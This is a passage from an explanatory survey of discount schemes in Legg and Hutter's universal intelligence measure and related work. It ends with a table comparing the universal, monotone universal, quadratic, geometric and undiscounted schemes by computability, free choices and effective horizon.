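*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turns the definition into a test that a computer can run. It drops the limit on total reward because nobody can tell in general whether a program will respect that limit. It also rejects geometric discounting, which would let the tester end a trial once the remaining rewards hardly matter, because such discounting gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learnt the most. The paper instead uses trials of a fixed length without a discount, which is the known lifetime that Hutter started from.

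Theoretical work can keep Legg and Hutter's original scheme, which leaves any discounting to the environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) does this, and considers only environments in which every agent's value is defined.

### Recent work

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a university course, Hutter promises a theory without parameters but still lists the choice of horizon as a problem. The 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, covers general discount sequences. Kim and Lee cite it for a definition broad enough to include the universal discount.

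Their own results do not extend to the universal discount or to Hutter's quadratic one, because neither falls as fast as a geometric discount. A search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that uses or discusses 2^(−K(k)) as a discount.

The table compares the options. "Free choices" does not include the choice of universal machine, which affects both versions of the universal discount and the environment weights in Legg and Hutter's measure.

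| Scheme | Computable? | Free choices | Effective horizon | Monotone? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, 2^(−K(k)) | no, only from below | none | eventually exceeds every computable function | no | computable planning, prompt collection of rewards, agreement with average reward |
| Monotone universal | no, only from below | what counts as one cycle | eventually exceeds every computable function | yes | computable planning, imitation of discounts that favour particular cycles |
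| Quadratic, 1/k² | yes | the exponent and the starting date | about the agent's age | yes | rewards far beyond the agent's age, even weak optimality in all computable environments |
| Geometric, γ^k | yes, for computable γ | γ | constant | yes | every task that needs a longer horizon |
| No discount, total reward at most 1 | no weights to compute, but no general test of the limit | a payment schedule for each environment | depends on the environment | all cycles count equally | a guaranteed best policy, direct control of far-sightedness |
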